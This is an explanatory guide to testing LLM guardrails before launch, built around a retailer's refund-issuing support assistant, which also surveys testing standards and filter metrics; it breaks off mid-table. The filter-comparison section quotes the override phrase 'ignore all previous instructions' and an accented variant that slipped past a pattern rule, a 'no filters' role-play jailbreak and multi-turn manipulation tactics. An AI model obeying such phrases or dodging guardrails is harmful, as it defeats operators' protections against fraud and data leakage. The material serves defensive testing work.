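# Testing LLM Applications with Guardrails Before Launch

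## How a guardrail framework handles a request

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text in reply to text. Many companies now build products on LLMs, such as customer-service assistants, document search and coding tools. Without checks, an LLM will sometimes produce abuse, invented facts, another customer's data or unauthorised discounts. Developers therefore add checks, usually called guardrails. Some inspect what users send, and others inspect what the model returns. A guardrail framework is software that runs these checks inside an application. Each check is called a filter, which may be a fixed rule, a trained classifier or a second language model.

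A retailer might build a support assistant that answers questions from the company's policy documents, can issue refunds, and receives 100,000 messages a day. Before launch, the retailer has to work out what to test, what the failures mean, and what to do about them. Failures are often hard to interpret. A wrongly paid refund might come from a misconfigured filter, which a week's work would fix, or from a weakness that no filter could have caught.

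### NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails is a widely used open-source Python library from NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *Overview*, it is meant to block, alter or validate user inputs and model responses that are unsafe, off-topic, malicious or against policy. The current version, 0.25.0, was released on 19 November 2026, but the older versions 0.24.1 and 0.23.0 made up about 61% of the last quarter's downloads, according to pepy.tech's *nemoguardrails* page. Alternatives include Guardrails AI, which checks and parses the model's output, LLM Guard, a set of individual filters, and Amazon's cloud service Bedrock Guardrails.

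The retailer's configuration could be short, with one file that names the main model and lists the filters by stage. The filters for incoming messages might include a pattern rule that detects card numbers, a step that replaces email addresses with placeholders, and a classifier that detects prompt injection (text written to override the application's instructions). The filters for outgoing replies might include a prompt for a second model to check whether the reply breaks company policy. Another file, written in NVIDIA's dialogue language Colang, holds a few example sentences under a label such as "report damaged item", and a flow that sets out what the assistant should do when a customer reports one. If no filters are listed, the library essentially forwards every request to the model. NVIDIA also warns that the built-in guardrails may not suit a given production use, so the retailer is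 responsible for choosing and adjusting them.

### One message from start to finish

A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, gives an order number and an email address, and asks for a £35 refund.

The input filters check this message before it reaches the main model. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, an input filter can allow, alter or reject a message. Here one filter replaces the email address with a placeholder and the others allow the message, so the edited version goes forward. If any filter had rejected it, the customer would have received a stock refusal and the main model would not have run.

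Next comes document retrieval. The application searches the policy documents for relevant passages, and retrieval filters can remove or edit a passage before it enters the model's prompt. Suppose the search returns the paragraph on damaged goods and also a staff memo about goodwill payments. A filter that looks for the words "internal use only" drops the memo, and the paragraph goes on. (In the library's default dialogue process this search actually happens a little later, just before the assistant composes its reply.)

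The dialogue rules depend partly on a language model's judgement. According to NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide*, the library compares the customer's message with the example sentences in the configuration, puts the five closest into a prompt and has a language model name the customer's intent. If the developer has written a flow for that intent, the flow fixes the next step. Otherwise, the language model picks the next step too. The developer's rules therefore work as intended only if the model labels the message correctly. If our customer had added that the company is run by idiots, the model might have labelled the message an insult, and the library would have followed the flow for insults even though the customer needed help with a broken kettle.

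The main model now receives the edited message, the conversation so far, the policy paragraph and a list of tools. It returns text, a tool call, or both. A tool call is a structured request, in this case the name of the refund function with an order number and an amount. The application, not the model, issues the refund if the call passes the guardrail checks.

The tool-call check addresses a gap that, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, guardrails on the model leave open: the model has already decided what to send, but nothing has yet verified that it is safe to act on. The ready-made check in NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* guide confirms only that the call names a tool on the declared list and that the arguments fit the declared format. It rejects a refund with no order number but allows one for a kettle that the customer dropped. It also allows a refund of £3,500 unless the developer has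 written a maximum into the format. The check doesn't test whether the customer deserves the money. That requires a trust boundary, which is a limit that ordinary code enforces whatever the model produces.

The retailer could easily miss two problems when reading the configuration. First, the ready-made check runs only on an experimental engine that the developer has to switch on. If the developer misspells the check's name, the library by default falls back to its standard engine without the check, and the only sign is a warning in the log. Second, the standard engine has its own tool-call filters, but according to NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library*, a configuration that defines user intents drops tool calls and returns only text. The dialogue rules above depend on user intents, so the retailer cannot enable all of these features in one configuration. It could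 have the dialogue flow start the refund as an action, or keep two configurations and route messages between them in its own code.

After the application runs the refund function, it returns the result to the model without passing it through the input filters. NVIDIA demonstrates this with a lookup tool that returns an abusive phrase instead of a client number. With only input filters, the assistant typically repeats the phrase to the user. If output filters are added, the user gets a refusal instead. In the retailer's case, the unfiltered text might be a delivery note written by a customer. Developers have to configure filters for tool results separately.

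Last, the output filters check the reply ("We have refunded £35 to your card") and can allow, edit or block it. They check only text, so a response that contains only a tool call bypasses them. The refund has already gone through by this point, so blocking the reply does not reverse it.

### Kinds of filter

A keyword or pattern rule blocks or flags text that matches a written pattern. NVIDIA suggests such rules for forbidden phrases, profanity and data in a fixed format, such as card numbers. A trained classifier is a model, usually small, that has learned from labelled examples. It scores each text, and the filter blocks any text that scores above a cut-off.

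Rob Geada compared pattern rules with a classifier inside NeMo Guardrails in a September 2026 walk-through for the software company Red Hat. A rule that looked for the phrase "ignore all previous instructions" caught it, but missed it when "Ignore" was written with an accent, as "Ignóre". Geada then wrote roughly 35 broader patterns, and later tried a classifier with 200 million parameters, small enough to check a message in about 90 milliseconds on a laptop. The results on 13 test messages were as follows.

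| Test messages | Broad patterns | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ordinary questions | blocked 0 | blocked 0 |
| 3 blunt attacks | blocked 3 | blocked 3 |
| 4 reworded attacks | blocked 0 | blocked 3 |
| 4 innocent messages with suspicious wording | blocked 4 | blocked 0 |

In one of the innocent messages, somebody asked how to turn off the filter on a webcam. The classifier's only error was allowing an invitation to play a game in which the model is an AI with no filters. The classifier made 12 correct decisions and the patterns made 5, though the comparison favors the classifier because Geada chose the last two groups to show where patterns fail. It still shows that patterns, which match wording, fail when people reword an attack or use the same words innocently.

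The remaining kind of filter uses a second language model as a checker. The library inserts the message into a prompt that describes the policy and asks for a yes or no answer on whether to block it. This checker can apply policies that can't be written as patterns, but NVIDIA acknowledges that its performance depends strongly on how well the chosen model follows the prompt. It can also block harmless messages. One of NVIDIA's sample prompts includes an instruction to block any message containing garbled language, which could block a message from a customer typing in a hurry on a phone. If a reasoning model reaches its output limit before giving a verdict, the library treats the empty answer as unsafe and blocks the message regardless of its content.

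Developers configure NeMo Guardrails by writing rules, but most of what the retailer has switched on is statistical. For jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), NVIDIA offers pattern-based detection, a trained detection model and a language-model self-check. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* also includes models from the open-source community and paid services from other companies. The dialogue rules need a language model too, to name the user's intent. A developer can read a pattern and know exactly what it will match, but can only find out how the other checks behave by running them on examples. Anyone testing another framework sold as rule-based should check for the same mixture.

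### Misses and false blocks

A miss is unacceptable content that a filter lets through, such as a message that gets the assistant to refund someone else's order. A false block is acceptable content that a filter blocks, such as the plea about the cracked kettle. The miss rate is the share of unacceptable content that gets through, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable content that is blocked. Geada's messages are seven attacks and six innocent messages, so the broad patterns had a miss rate of 4 in 7 and a false-block rate of 4 in 6. The classifier's rates were 1 in 7 and 0 in 6.

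The retailer has to judge both rates against its traffic. Suppose that 100 of its 100,000 daily messages are attacks. A false-block rate of 1% would block 999 ordinary messages a day, and a miss rate of 10% would let through ten attacks. Those ten attacks may still do more harm than the 999 false blocks if each one costs the retailer a refund. Raising a classifier's cut-off reduces false blocks but tends to increase misses, so someone at the retailer has to decide how to trade one off against the other.

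Someone also has to decide what counts as unacceptable. Geada treated a question about the assistant's instructions as an attack. A retailer with nothing confidential in its instructions might allow that question, and would then count the classifier's block as a false block.

### Why the same message can get different answers

An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same message can therefore produce a different reply, a different intent label or, where a second model acts as checker, a different verdict. Setting the randomness to zero reduces this variation but does not eliminate it. Providers process many requests together, which can cause small rounding differences that change the choice between tokens with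 nearly equal probabilities. Providers also sometimes change a model without changing its name.

An ordinary software test runs a fixed input once and compares the result with the expected one. If the retailer's checker wrongly allows a refund scam one time in twenty, a single test will miss the error nineteen times in twenty, and the scammer can send the message again.

Ordinary tests are still useful. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the library has included a fake model since version 0.22.0, which returns prepared answers so that developers can test a configuration without calling a real model. The retailer can use it to confirm that a "block" verdict produces a refusal. Such faults have occurred in the framework itself. The *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 list a fix for a case in which the library failed to parse a safety model's answer and treated the check as successful. But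 because developers write the fake model's answers themselves, these tests can't measure how often the real model will mislabel a customer or fall for a scam.

For that, the retailer needs repeated tests on realistic messages. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends running at least part of the test set several times. Under the guidelines, an evaluation is too unstable for confident conclusions if its results vary widely between runs. The guidelines present this kind of testing as a complement to conventional software tests and divide it according to the tester's position.

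Output testing checks the finished application without examining its internals. The retailer's testers send messages through the chat window, as customers would, and check the replies. Because this assistant can issue refunds, they should also check the refund ledger.

Component testing checks the parts of an application separately. A tester can run one part alone, for example by feeding labelled messages to the injection classifier. NVIDIA's *Running Checks with Guardrails* describes a function for this that reports which filter blocked a message without generating a reply. A tester can also switch a part off and repeat the same tests. If switching off the output filter doesn't change the number of bad replies, the filter is adding little but delay. NVIDIA's evaluation tools also test each type of filter separately, although the results in *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* date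 from 2023 and early 2024. Component testing is worth doing even when the outputs look right. IMDA gives the example of an application that answers correctly despite having retrieved irrelevant documents. The retailer's assistant might quote the right returns period from the wrong policy, and its answer could become wrong when either policy changes.

Red teaming means probing the application interactively for failures that a fixed test set does not contain. A tester might ask for a refund, get a refusal, claim to be a store manager, get another refusal, and then spread the request over six friendly messages. A fixed list of single messages would miss this sequence, because each move depends on the last reply. IMDA also counts harmless probing as red teaming, so another tester might play a customer who confuses two orders, to see which one the assistant refunds.

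## What laws and standards ask for before launch

AI law usually doesn't require pre-launch tests for an ordinary support assistant like the retailer's, or set a score it must reach. Several governments and standards bodies have still described what good testing involves. Their texts differ in whom they cover, whether they are binding, what a developer must test, and whether they set a score to reach. Only one, from China, sets numbers in any detail.

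### China's GB/T 45654-2025

The Chinese national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public. It mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which describes a general chatbot better than a shop's support assistant, but a retailer operating in China would still fit the definition of a provider.

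The letters "GB/T" mark a recommended standard rather than a compulsory "GB" one. However, China's 2023 Interim Measures require the targeted services to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities, and the standard's introduction lists filing and registration among the work it supports. Officials who check filings against the standard can make its recommended figures matter in practice, but it is uncertain how often they do. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) write in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

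The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern politics and public order, such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism or spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of individual rights, such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, mainly concern sensitive services such as medical information. An assessor then prepares four sets of test material.

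| Material | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Update at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each political or public-order risk, 100 for each kind of discrimination | weekly |
| Questions that probe for unsafe content | 2,000 | 50 for each of those 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the same 17 risks | monthly |
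| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 for each of a list of subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnicity, gender and health | monthly |

The fourth set, which contains questions a model should answer, deliberately covers sensitive subjects. A model that refuses anything near politics would do well on the third set but badly on the fourth. For a specialised model, the fourth set may omit irrelevant subjects, but they must then appear among the questions the model should refuse. For example, a support assistant tested this way would have to decline questions about Chinese history.

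To test for unsafe content, the assessor draws at least 1,000 of the probing questions at random for people to grade, and at least 1,000 for software to grade with keywords or classifiers. Under both methods, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. For refusals, people grade at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal sets. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of those it should answer. With 300 questions from each set, that means at least 285 refusals in the first case and at most 15 in the second. (How much a sample of that size can prove is a separate matter.)

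The 90% minimum is a requirement in the main text, but the two refusal rates, the sample sizes and the sizes of the question sets are in an appendix marked "for Reference". On refusals, the main text calls only for the model to refuse obviously extreme questions and questions that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others.

#### What the figures measure

The 90% figure applies to the model alone. The standard defines model-generated content as what the model outputs directly, before any further processing, so an output filter cannot improve the score. Suppose the retailer's model gives an unsafe answer to 15% of the test questions and the output filter catches every one. Customers would see no unsafe answers, but the model would still fail. A model that scores 92% would pass whether or not its output filter works.

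Other clauses prescribe mechanisms instead of results. Clause 6.5 requires providers to use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to detect illegal or harmful input, and to announce a rule for suspending service to users who keep entering it. Clause 5.3 requires providers to continuously monitor inputs for injection and similar attacks. When a model runs on the user's device, clause 6.7 requires a security module that reviews generated content with technologies such as keyword libraries.

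The appendix tells assessors to check these mechanisms mostly by reading documents. For input detection, they review the technical documentation to see whether a mechanism is in place. For attacks, they look for a detection solution and monitoring logs. Neither check measures a miss rate or a false-block rate, so a document review would not expose a keyword filter as weak as the phrase rule that Geada defeated with one accented letter.

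The standard also requires providers to adopt technical measures to reduce errors, but it sets no acceptable error rate for an ordinary service. It gives a retailer no figure for judging an assistant that quotes a 60-day returns period when the policy allows 30. Providers must also have a management process for repeating the safety assessment after important model updates, which would matter to a company whose supplier changes the model every few months.

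So the most detailed official numbers available mostly cover the model and include very little about the guardrails around it. A team that builds on someone else's model could meet the 90% minimum without testing anything it built itself.

### Singapore's Starter Kit

By contrast, Singapore's Starter Kit (version 1.0, January 2026) concerns the finished application and sets no general pass mark. IMDA drew on tests by more than 30 companies in an earlier pilot and on comments from more than 60. The voluntary kit covers applications that perform text-based tasks, such as answering questions and summarising documents, and is meant for use once the guardrails are in place. IMDA lists AI agents under future work, so the kit is less useful to the retailer for the refund function than for the conversation around it.

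IMDA organises the testing around five risks. For the retailer they might look like this:

- **Hallucination and inaccuracy:** the assistant invents a returns policy.
- **Bias in decision making:** it treats the same complaint differently depending on the customer's name.
- **Undesirable content:** it insults a customer or gives dangerous advice about a damaged appliance.
- **Data leakage:** it reveals another customer's address.
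- **Vulnerability to adversarial prompts:** a scammer talks it into breaking its rules.

In the first of three steps, the developer decides which risks matter for the application, how much to test for them, and what result would be good enough. IMDA suggests starting from common uses of the product and asking which risks each one raises. A risk is material if a bad output could have legal consequences, damage the company's reputation, or affect safety or people's life opportunities. IMDA recommends a few simple tests even for risks that don't seem material.

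The second step is to test the application's outputs and then its components. This order suits a team with limited time, because output tests show whether customers would meet a problem at all, and component tests help to find where it arises. If the assistant reveals an address, the team can then test the output filter, the input filter and the instructions given to the model. For undesirable content and data leakage, the kit also includes output tests of helpfulness, which check whether the application has become too cautious and wrongly blocks requests. The Chinese standard has a similar check, which uses questions that a model should answer.

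In the third step, the developer compares the results with the pass marks from the first step and decides what to fix and test again.

IMDA suggests testing with at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one, though it says there is no "magic number" and that higher risks call for more unusual cases. These sets are far smaller than the Chinese question sets, partly because each covers only one topic and partly because IMDA wants people to be able to review the results.

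IMDA says no universal baseline could apply to all applications, because a medical diagnosis tool needs a different level of accuracy from a general enquiry service. Each organisation therefore has to set its own pass mark, and IMDA advises doing so before testing starts. The kit gives the retailer a plan to follow, but the retailer still has to make the hardest decision, which is how well its application must perform to pass.

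### A draft international standard

Singapore has also proposed an international version, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, a planned technical specification from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. DIN, the German standards institute, dates the start of the project to 12 September 2025 in *Artificial intelligence*. Experts were due to discuss it in Singapore in April 2026, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). By mid-2026 a working group had prepared a draft, according to ISO. ISO still listed the project at stage 20.00, an early stage at which a project has entered the work programme, so no company can yet claim to meet the specification.

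The specification proposed in *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, published by the British standards body BSI, will cover systems that take text prompts and return generated text, which includes most support assistants. Its planned contents are definitions, requirements and guidance for assessing quality and safety, methods for interpreting results, and good practice in documenting them. Red teaming is central, but the proposal limits it to attacks through prompts and excludes techniques such as poisoning the training data. The proposal treats benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with agreed scoring, as a complement to red teaming. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes AI benchmarks and is helping to write the specification, expects it also to address what makes a benchmark useful.

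According to the proposal, the document will describe what an assessment needs to cover but will not set quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. Like other ISO documents, it will be voluntary, though a customer could require it in a contract. Assistants assessed under it should at least have gone through a similar process, even if their developers chose different pass marks.

### The EU AI Act

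The European Union's AI Act requires testing before release, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the consolidated text as amended in July 2026, providers must test these systems before putting them on the market or into service, "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit each system's intended purpose. This means the provider decides beforehand what to measure and what error rate to accept, since the article doesn't set one.

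The provider must test the system to ensure that it performs consistently for its purpose. The provider must also assess the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which for a chatbot would surely include prompt injection, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Since this process continues throughout the system's life, a single round of tests before launch would not be enough.

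None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 9. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as machinery, have until 2 August 2028, a date given in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. According to the recitals (explanatory notes) to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators postponed the rules because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late, as were the national bodies that would check compliance.

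#### Why most support assistants fall outside

A stand-alone system is high-risk only if its intended purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III. The list covers particular uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. It does not include deciding whether to refund a customer for a broken kettle. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, so a use that merely resembles a listed one does not count.

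The other route to high-risk status is through product safety law, for example when an AI system serves as a safety component of a machine. The amending law narrows that route too, by excluding systems intended solely for user assistance, convenience or service efficiency from what counts as a safety component.

Small differences in what a support assistant does can make it high-risk, as examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* show. An assistant that helps people fill in a credit application is not high-risk if it plays no part in the credit assessment, even if it tells them how an answer may affect their chances. A system that handles complaints about a loan decision is not high-risk either. But a chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about one person's claim for care benefits is high-risk, because its answers can influence whether that person gets them. An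 exemption applies if the chatbot only looks up facts, such as the claimant's age, and the official has to review them. A chatbot that judges how urgently people in a mental health crisis need help is also high-risk.

The retailer's position could therefore change if it began to sell kettles on credit and had the assistant score customers' creditworthiness, because credit scoring is a listed use. Moving the scoring into a separate module would not help, because under the draft guidelines the Commission assesses linked components, including cooperating agents, as a whole when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. Having an employee approve each decision would not by itself change the classification either. The guidelines may still change, and the compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

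#### Two rules that apply sooner

Some duties apply even to assistants outside the high-risk category. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required providers of certain systems to tell people that they are interacting with AI, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes. The retailer should check that the notice appears and that no filter removes it.

The other rule deals with guardrails directly. From 2 December 2026, the Act prohibits AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as systems without reasonable safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible. The recitals to the amending law include "runtime prompt guardrails" and content filters among the possible safeguards. To be adequate, safeguards should match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent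 or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, taking into account foreseeable attempts to bypass them.

This rule poses little risk for a company with a text-only support assistant. It matters more to a fashion retailer whose assistant generates pictures of customers trying on clothes, because some users will try to make it undress people. The recitals allow ordinary try-on tools, but the retailer would need evidence that its guardrails hold up against that misuse, and it probably couldn't show this "demonstrably" without testing them. Unlike the Chinese clauses on input detection, this rule requires more than having a filter, though it again sets no number.

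### US federal agencies and NIST

The closest American counterpart is Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers federal agencies' own use of AI and does not bind private companies. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must complete an impact assessment and test the system in a way that reflects the results expected in real use. An agency without access to the supplier's model or code must test another way, such as by sending queries to the service and examining the answers, which is a form of output testing.

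The memorandum does not set a passing score. The testing rule would normally not apply to an agency chatbot that gives out office opening hours, but it would apply to one whose output decides benefit claims. The EU draws the line in roughly the same place, but it relies on a list of uses, while the American test depends on the effect of a decision. A company that sells to agencies may have to follow these requirements under its contracts.

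Private companies more often turn to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) and the companion profile for generative AI (2024) are voluntary. Under the framework's "Measure" function, an organisation chooses suitable metrics, tests the system in conditions similar to those of its intended use, and documents the results. Neither document sets a general passing score for release. IMDA wrote its Starter Kit to align with the "Measure" function, so a retailer that follows the kit will have done much of what NIST recommends on testing.

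### Fixed numbers or context-specific ones

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Binding? | What needs testing | Sets a number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Providers of generative AI to the public | Recommended, but supports official filing | The model's direct output and refusals; for filters, mainly that they exist | Yes |
| Starter Kit | Developers and testers of LLM applications | No | The finished application, then its components | Suggested test sizes, no general pass mark |
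| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Assessors of text-generating systems | No, and still in draft | The system, by red teaming and benchmarks | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | The system, against limits the provider sets beforehand | No |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | US agencies using high-impact AI | Yes | The system, as the agency expects to use it | No |
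| NIST framework | Any organisation | No | The system, in conditions close to real use | No |

The main argument for fixed numbers is that they are easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a model refused 285 of 300 questions without arguing about what would be "appropriate", and a developer with a late product can't quietly accept a lower score. Fixed numbers should also make products easier to compare. The proposal for ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 says companies now assess their systems inconsistently, so a buyer can't tell whether one supplier's 95% means the same as another's.

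The Chinese standard sets a shared pass mark and specifies the number and subjects of the questions, but not their difficulty, so scores are comparable only if the questions are equally hard. For example, Geada's broad patterns would have scored 100% on a test containing only the blunt attacks and 0% on one containing only the reworded attacks.

An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose an assessor's bank has exactly 2,000 probing questions, including the minimum of 50 each on terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. A model that failed every terrorism question would lose only about 2.5 percentage points in a random sample. If it failed every question on all three subjects and answered the rest safely, it would still pass with about 92.5%. A regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum score for each risk, but the test would then need many more questions.

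The main argument for context-specific limits is that some failures do more harm than others. The 5% limit on wrongly refused questions may be reasonable for a general chatbot facing delicate questions about history. If the retailer accepted the same rate for its 99,900 ordinary messages a day, its assistant would turn away 4,995 of them. Letting through 5% of 100 daily attacks would mean five successful attacks a day. The retailer could accept that if each one cost it a £35 refund, but perhaps not if each one exposed a customer's home address.

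Numerical limits chosen for each context may be too lax, because the company that wants to launch usually sets them. Article 9 partly guards against this by requiring a provider to choose its limits before testing and be able to defend them as suited to the system's purpose. A regulator who thinks the limits are too lax still has to argue each case with a company that knows the product better. Where no law applies, as with the retailer's assistant, nobody outside the company may ever see the limits.

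A compromise would be to share the questions and let each company set its own pass mark. Outsiders could then compare scores, while a medical assistant could have a different pass mark from a poetry generator. IMDA has begun to do something like this by recommending public benchmarks for common risks, including one from MLCommons for harmful content and one from Microsoft for instructions hidden in documents. It recommends none for data leakage, because what counts as a leak depends on the data an application can reach. The retailer could therefore compare its assistant with others on how often it produces hateful text. But it would have to write its own test for whether the assistant reveals another customer's order, and could compare those results only with results from earlier versions of the assistant.

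## Testing each filter separately

A filter either blocks a message or lets it through, so testers can run it on messages whose correct outcome they already know and count its mistakes. Suppose the retailer starts with the classifier that screens incoming messages for attempted fraud. Most of the work is deciding which test messages the classifier should block.

### From policy to labelled examples

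The first step is to write a policy, because without one testers can't tell whether a block was a mistake. A rule like "Block fraud" is too vague to apply, so the policy needs specific rules such as "Block any request for a refund on an order that the sender did not place." In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split more than 150 official policy documents into over 1,000 rules to build a test set for guardrails. Each rule forbids one thing, so a tester can trace a failure to a particular rule.

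An assistant with a narrow job also needs a list of the requests it should handle. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe in *Persona Guardrail* how Uber writes such lists for its customer-facing assistants. A language model drafts the list from the assistant's code and product documents. The filter then runs on live traffic in "shadow mode", where it records verdicts but blocks nothing, and the team adds legitimate requests that the draft left out. The retailer has no live traffic before launch, but it probably has years of emails and chats between customers and human staff that it could use instead.

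The examples come next, and should include acceptable, borderline and unacceptable messages. The borderline ones are the hardest to write. Kang and colleagues generated many of theirs in pairs, by taking a message that broke a rule and having a language model change as few words as possible to make its purpose harmless. The retailer could pair "My neighbour's parcel came to me, refund it to my card" with "My neighbour's parcel came to me, how do I send it back?"

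People then label each example, ideally without seeing one another's answers. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) had two specialists label Chinese legal questions and a third settle their disagreements. Such disagreements can be common. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used three language models to label 32,460 samples as safe or unsafe and to name the kind of violation. The models did not fully agree on 12,327 samples (38%), so human judges decided those. If the retailer's staff can't agree about a woman who wants a refund on a kettle that her mother ordered for her, the retailer should add a sentence to the policy to cover that case before judging the filter on it.

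The team should also split the examples, using one part to adjust the filter and the other for the final measurement. Otherwise the final score partly measures how well the team has fitted the filter to those particular examples. Chen found and removed 28 violations that appeared in both the training and test files.

Finally, the testers run the filter on every example, several times if it relies on a language model. They should record each score as well as the verdict, because they will need the scores to choose a cut-off.

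### Counting four outcomes

Each verdict falls into one of four groups.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable message | correct block | miss |
| Acceptable message | false block | correct pass |

Four rates follow from the counts:

- miss rate = misses ÷ (misses + correct blocks)
- false-block rate = false blocks ÷ (false blocks + correct passes)
- recall = correct blocks ÷ (correct blocks + misses), which equals 1 − miss rate
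- precision = correct blocks ÷ (correct blocks + false blocks)

Recall is the share of unacceptable messages that the filter catches. Precision is the share of its blocks that are right.

*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina et al., 2026) describes a filter in a system that drafts email replies. The filter uses fixed patterns to check each draft for personal data and forbidden promises before it goes out. On 29 labelled drafts, it had a precision of 0.733, a recall of 0.688 and a false-block rate of 0.308. Those rates fit 11 correct blocks, 5 misses, 4 false blocks and 9 correct passes (11 ÷ 15, 11 ÷ 16 and 4 ÷ 13).

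The individual mistakes are more useful than the rates. The misses included a bank account number in lower case, a card number with dots between the digits, and a promise of reimbursement in words that were not on the list. The false blocks came from harmless numbers that resembled sensitive ones, including a 16-digit order reference and a 14-digit invoice number that the filter flagged as card numbers. The retailer's own card-number rule could easily make the same mistake, because customers often quote order numbers.

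Grynets and colleagues warn against reading their figures as error rates in ordinary use. They included at least ten clear violations and eight clean drafts, and wrote the rest to slip past the filter's published patterns. The results show how such a filter fails, but measuring how often it fails would require a representative sample of real drafts.

They also advise against combining precision and recall into a single number, usually the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). F1 treats the two as equally important, but in their system a false block wastes a reviewer's time, while a miss can let a real violation through.

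Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is an even worse measure when violations are rare. When Mo and colleagues tested one filter on data from sources it had not been trained on, its accuracy was 81% but its F1 score on unsafe content was only 37%. The problem is more extreme with the retailer's traffic.

### When most blocks are wrong

Suppose the retailer should block 500 of its 100,000 daily messages, consisting of the 100 attacks assumed earlier and 400 cruder attempts at fraud. A filter that catches 90% of them correctly blocks 450 and misses 50. If it also blocks 2% of the other 99,500 messages, that adds 1,990 false blocks. Only 450 of its 2,440 blocks are then correct, a precision of about 18%.

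A test set would probably hide this. With 500 unacceptable and 500 acceptable examples, the same filter would make 450 correct blocks and 10 false ones, for a precision of 98%. Recall and the false-block rate are the same in both cases, because each looks at only one kind of message. Precision depends on the mixture, so a team should recalculate it for the traffic it expects:

precision = s × recall ÷ (s × recall + (1 − s) × false-block rate)

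Here s is the share of traffic that is unacceptable, in this case 0.005. At the same recall, the filter would need a false-block rate of about 0.45% for even half of its blocks to be correct.

A filter can perform badly despite high accuracy. This one classifies 98% of the retailer's messages correctly, but a filter that blocked nothing would classify 99.5% of them correctly.

A filter with low precision can still be useful. If a block only sends the customer to a human agent, the retailer might accept four wrong blocks for each right one. But if a block ends the conversation, the filter wrongly refuses 1,990 customers a day.

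### Choosing the cut-off

Suppose the classifier gives a message a probability p of being unacceptable. Letting the message through has an expected cost of p × M, where M is the cost of a miss. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of a false block. Blocking is cheaper when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M).

If missing a fraudulent message costs as much as blocking a legitimate one, the cut-off is a fraud probability of 0.5. If a miss costs the retailer £35 and a false block costs £2 of an agent's time, the cut-off is 2 ÷ (2 + 35), or about 0.05, so the retailer should block a message with even a 6% chance of being fraudulent.

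The rule works only if the scores are real probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the messages scored 0.8 are unacceptable. Many classifiers don't meet that condition. Chen found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 13 percentage points for a conventional classifier, and about 1 point for a model tuned and checked for this purpose.

Scores that are accurate on the test set can be wrong in use, because unacceptable messages are much rarer in real traffic. If half the test set is unacceptable, a score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that a message is unacceptable. In the retailer's traffic, where acceptable messages outnumber unacceptable ones 199 to 1, the odds for a message with the same score are 9 to 199, or about a 4% chance. To block messages at a real probability of 0.05, the retailer would need a cut-off of about 0.91 on the test-set scores.

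A simpler method is to try several cut-offs on the labelled examples, scale the two error rates to the expected traffic, and compare total costs. The table shows this for an invented classifier, assuming each miss costs £35.

| Cut-off | Misses a day | False blocks a day | Daily cost if a false block costs £1 | £2 | £20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
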